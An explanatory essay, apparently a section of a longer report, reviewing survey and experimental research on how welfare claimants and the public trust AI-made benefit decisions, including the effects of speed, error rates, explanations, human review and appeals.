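Agencies often promote AI as a way to pay people sooner. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the US and the UK how many extra mistakes they would accept in exchange for faster decisions. In the first of three surveys, 987 Americans compared public servants, who took eight weeks to decide a claim, with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful refusals. They rated each combination of speed and errors from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

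On average, saving a week made up for 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals. In the UK survey, which was about Universal Credit and started from a four-week wait, the figure was 5 points. Benefit recipients were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK.

This gap is consistent but fairly small. The Max Planck Society's press release *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) overstates it in describing "the fundamental rejection among those affected". When UK survey respondents were offered a program exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, their average answer was 45.4, a slight preference for humans.

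Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. American non-recipients overestimated recipients' willingness to let AI decide by 6.4 points. UK participants earned 3p for each guess within five points of the other group's average, but non-recipients still overestimated by 4.2 points. British recipients' guesses about non-recipients were nearly right. The researchers found no good evidence that non-recipients guessed better if they had claimed another benefit or knew someone on Universal Credit. A project manager who wants to know what claimants would accept therefore has to ask them.

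The third survey asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI programs. Respondents were told that public servants took 40 working days and had a wrongful refusal rate of 30 per cent. The survey estimated that halving the wait would make up for a rise in that rate from 30 to about 33 per cent. Recipients gave errors almost as much weight as other people did but gave speed only about half as much, which is surprising because they are the ones who wait. Dong and colleagues suggest that recipients may care about other things that non-recipients don't recognise, but the survey couldn't show what those are.

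### Food-aid applicants and a chatbot

For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), Jo, Zhang and colleagues interviewed ten people whose SNAP applications had failed at least once. Each read a mock refusal letter and then questioned a chatbot that the researchers had built with GPT-4o and a state policy manual.

The applicants described vague refusals that left them reapplying without knowing what had gone wrong, and hours on hold when they phoned for help. Several liked the chatbot because it explained the letter at length and they could ask as many questions as they wanted without feeling they were wasting someone's time. But some worried that a machine would apply the rules more strictly than a person, or that nobody would listen to them.

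Distrust would also have created extra work. One applicant would have checked the chatbot's answers on the official website and then phoned the office, rejoining the queue that the chatbot was supposed to replace. The same person would have phoned to ask whether it was safe to give the chatbot a case number, despite regularly emailing such details to caseworkers.

Five of the ten accepted the chatbot's answers without checking them. Jo and colleagues call this overtrust, but they had not formally measured the chatbot's accuracy, so they can't tell whether these five trusted it too much. If it got about three in four questions right, as Nava's chatbot did, someone who asked four questions could expect about one wrong answer, which might lead her to send the wrong document and lose weeks. Someone who checked all four answers would mostly be confirming correct ones.

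The applicants had no such figures either, and their opinions came mostly from experience and guesswork. One expected AI to be neutral because a caseworker had once falsely recorded an income of tens of thousands of dollars. Even so, this applicant preferred to get information from caseworkers. Jo and colleagues recommend publishing the accuracy of both caseworkers and chatbots, though they aren't sure this would change people's minds. Their ten interviewees came from a Reddit forum and nine had degrees, so they were probably more comfortable with the technology than most applicants.

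### Access to the algorithm or a stated reason

An agency can be open about a decision by letting people inspect the algorithm or by telling the claimant the reasons for it. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested both in experiments with two invented cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation had a bigger effect on trust than access to the algorithm, and some of that trust extended to the official responsible for the decision. But the effects were not robust across the two cases.

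Fang and colleagues repeated the research in 2025. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, because explanation raised trust again but access mattered too. Access to the code can be useful even if it doesn't reassure anyone, because it lets groups such as Civio look for faults.

Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,921 people in 20 countries for *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* and found that explainability did not appear to affect trust. People who understood statistics better trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, and their caution may be justified. There is also some evidence that too much transparency can lower trust, possibly because it raises new concerns.

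### Empty reasons and unread explanations

People respond even to explanations that tell them almost nothing, so an agency may be able to earn trust without giving informative ones. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany letters about a daycare place, a university application and a refugee's request to move to another city. Some letters gave no reason, while others stated only that the decision followed the "applicable regulations". The rest gave the general rule, either alone or with a reason specific to the applicant. Half the participants read that an official had made the decision, and half that it was fully automated.

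Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the rating compared with a letter that gave none.

| Reason in the letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The rule, and why this application failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

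Participants rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points lower than officials' decisions when no reason was given, but only about 0.2 points lower when there was a specific reason. This is the best evidence that explanation can make automated decisions more acceptable. Participants also valued a specific reason far more than an empty one.

However, the participants could not tell whether the specific reason was true. "Your income of $3,683 a month is above the limit" is specific to Dana, so it would probably have scored well. The experiment also measured perceived fairness rather than trust, and the participants were judging other people's cases, none of which involved a cash benefit.

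Research on policing produced a similar result. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give recommendations to the public. Explaining the procedure, the reasons or both raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The researchers suggest that people may appreciate the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

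An explanation may increase people's trust even if they don't read it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people who merely believed an explanation was available felt they understood an algorithm, and that this feeling could lead them to rely on it without good reason. If an agency added a "How we decided" link to every refusal, it could gain some trust even from people who never click on the link.

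### A person in the decision

Human review can also reassure people, even when the reviewer does very little. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm deciding alone was less fair than a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a faulty system look legitimate.

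The same thing could happen in a benefits office. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that people may assume a human overseer can explain or change a decision when the overseer can do neither. An older Australian who has talked to a friendly assessor may well trust her funding level more, even though the assessor can't change it.

Not every experiment has found this effect. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people judged an invented loan application. Explanations improved their view of how fairly the lender had informed them, but the study found no evidence that human oversight made the process seem fairer. A later study of policy enforcement, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), found that people's views of the decision-maker's ability,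 good intentions and honesty were affected by who made the decision, but not by the type of model or the source of its data.

In all these experiments, the human involvement was in making the decision. None tested the effect of having somebody who answers the phone, can see the claimant's file and can correct it, which is what Dana needs when a letter confuses her. The applicants Jo and colleagues interviewed complained that it was hard to reach anyone, so such a person could matter a lot to claimants, but nobody has measured how much.

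### The promise of an appeal

Evidence on appeals is also limited. In the loan experiment, the right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but participants could still give low ratings to their voice and influence over the outcome. Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier research in which none of the appeal designs tested made decisions seem fairer.

Some participants in the UK survey on Universal Credit were told that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but being told had no statistically significant effect on whether they preferred AI or a human. The Max Planck Society press release describes the result as a slight increase in trust, which the data don't support.

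These experiments tested only the promise of an appeal, which people have good reason to discount. In South Africa, claimants said that nearly every grant appeal failed, so a right of appeal is unlikely to reassure anyone there. A claimant who appeals and gets her money back within days might feel very differently, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Does better performance raise trust?

Knowing a decision's outcome affects how much people trust it. In *Artificial fairness?*, 642 people read about a police decision that was made by either a human or an algorithm and that either succeeded or failed. They trusted human decisions more than algorithmic ones, but whether the decision succeeded affected trust about 1.5 times as much as who made it. One success doesn't show that a method is reliable, so this trust isn't entirely well placed, but it is better placed than trust based on a paragraph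 of reasons.

In Dong and colleagues' UK survey, participants' trust in the government was more closely linked to the program's error rate than to its speed. The survey asked how their trust would change right after asking whether they preferred the program, so some people may have answered the trust question to match their stated preference. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, more than 3,000 people in Germany chose between algorithms for policing or for predicting skin cancer, and they gave up transparency for small improvements in effectiveness.

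In these studies, the researchers told participants how well each system worked. Claimants rarely have that information. If an agency halves its wrongful refusals but doesn't publish independently checked figures, Dana can't know that the agency deserves more trust.

### Repairing trust after an error

The claim that explanation restores trust concerns people who have lost it, but none of these experiments followed people whom an agency had wrongly refused benefits and later repaid. So the experiments can't show whether an explanation would help those people, or whether they would care more about an apology, quick repayment or proof that the agency had fixed the fault for everyone else.

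An agency could learn more from a trial with real letters. It would send different kinds of refusal letter at random, have independent reviewers work out which refusals were wrong, and see who appealed. Suppose that each kind of letter goes to 1,000 people, 200 of whom the agency has wrongly refused, and that these are the results:

| Letter | Appeals by wrongly refused people | Appeals by correctly refused people | Total appeals |
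|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Polite but empty reason | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Figures the claimant can check | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The letter with the empty reason leads to the fewest appeals. Of the 200 people wrongly refused, 170 don't appeal after receiving it, compared with 80 after receiving figures they can check. Yet the people who receive the empty reason might well report the most trust, so an agency that judged its letters by complaints or satisfaction surveys could easily choose the one that leaves the most eligible people without food aid.
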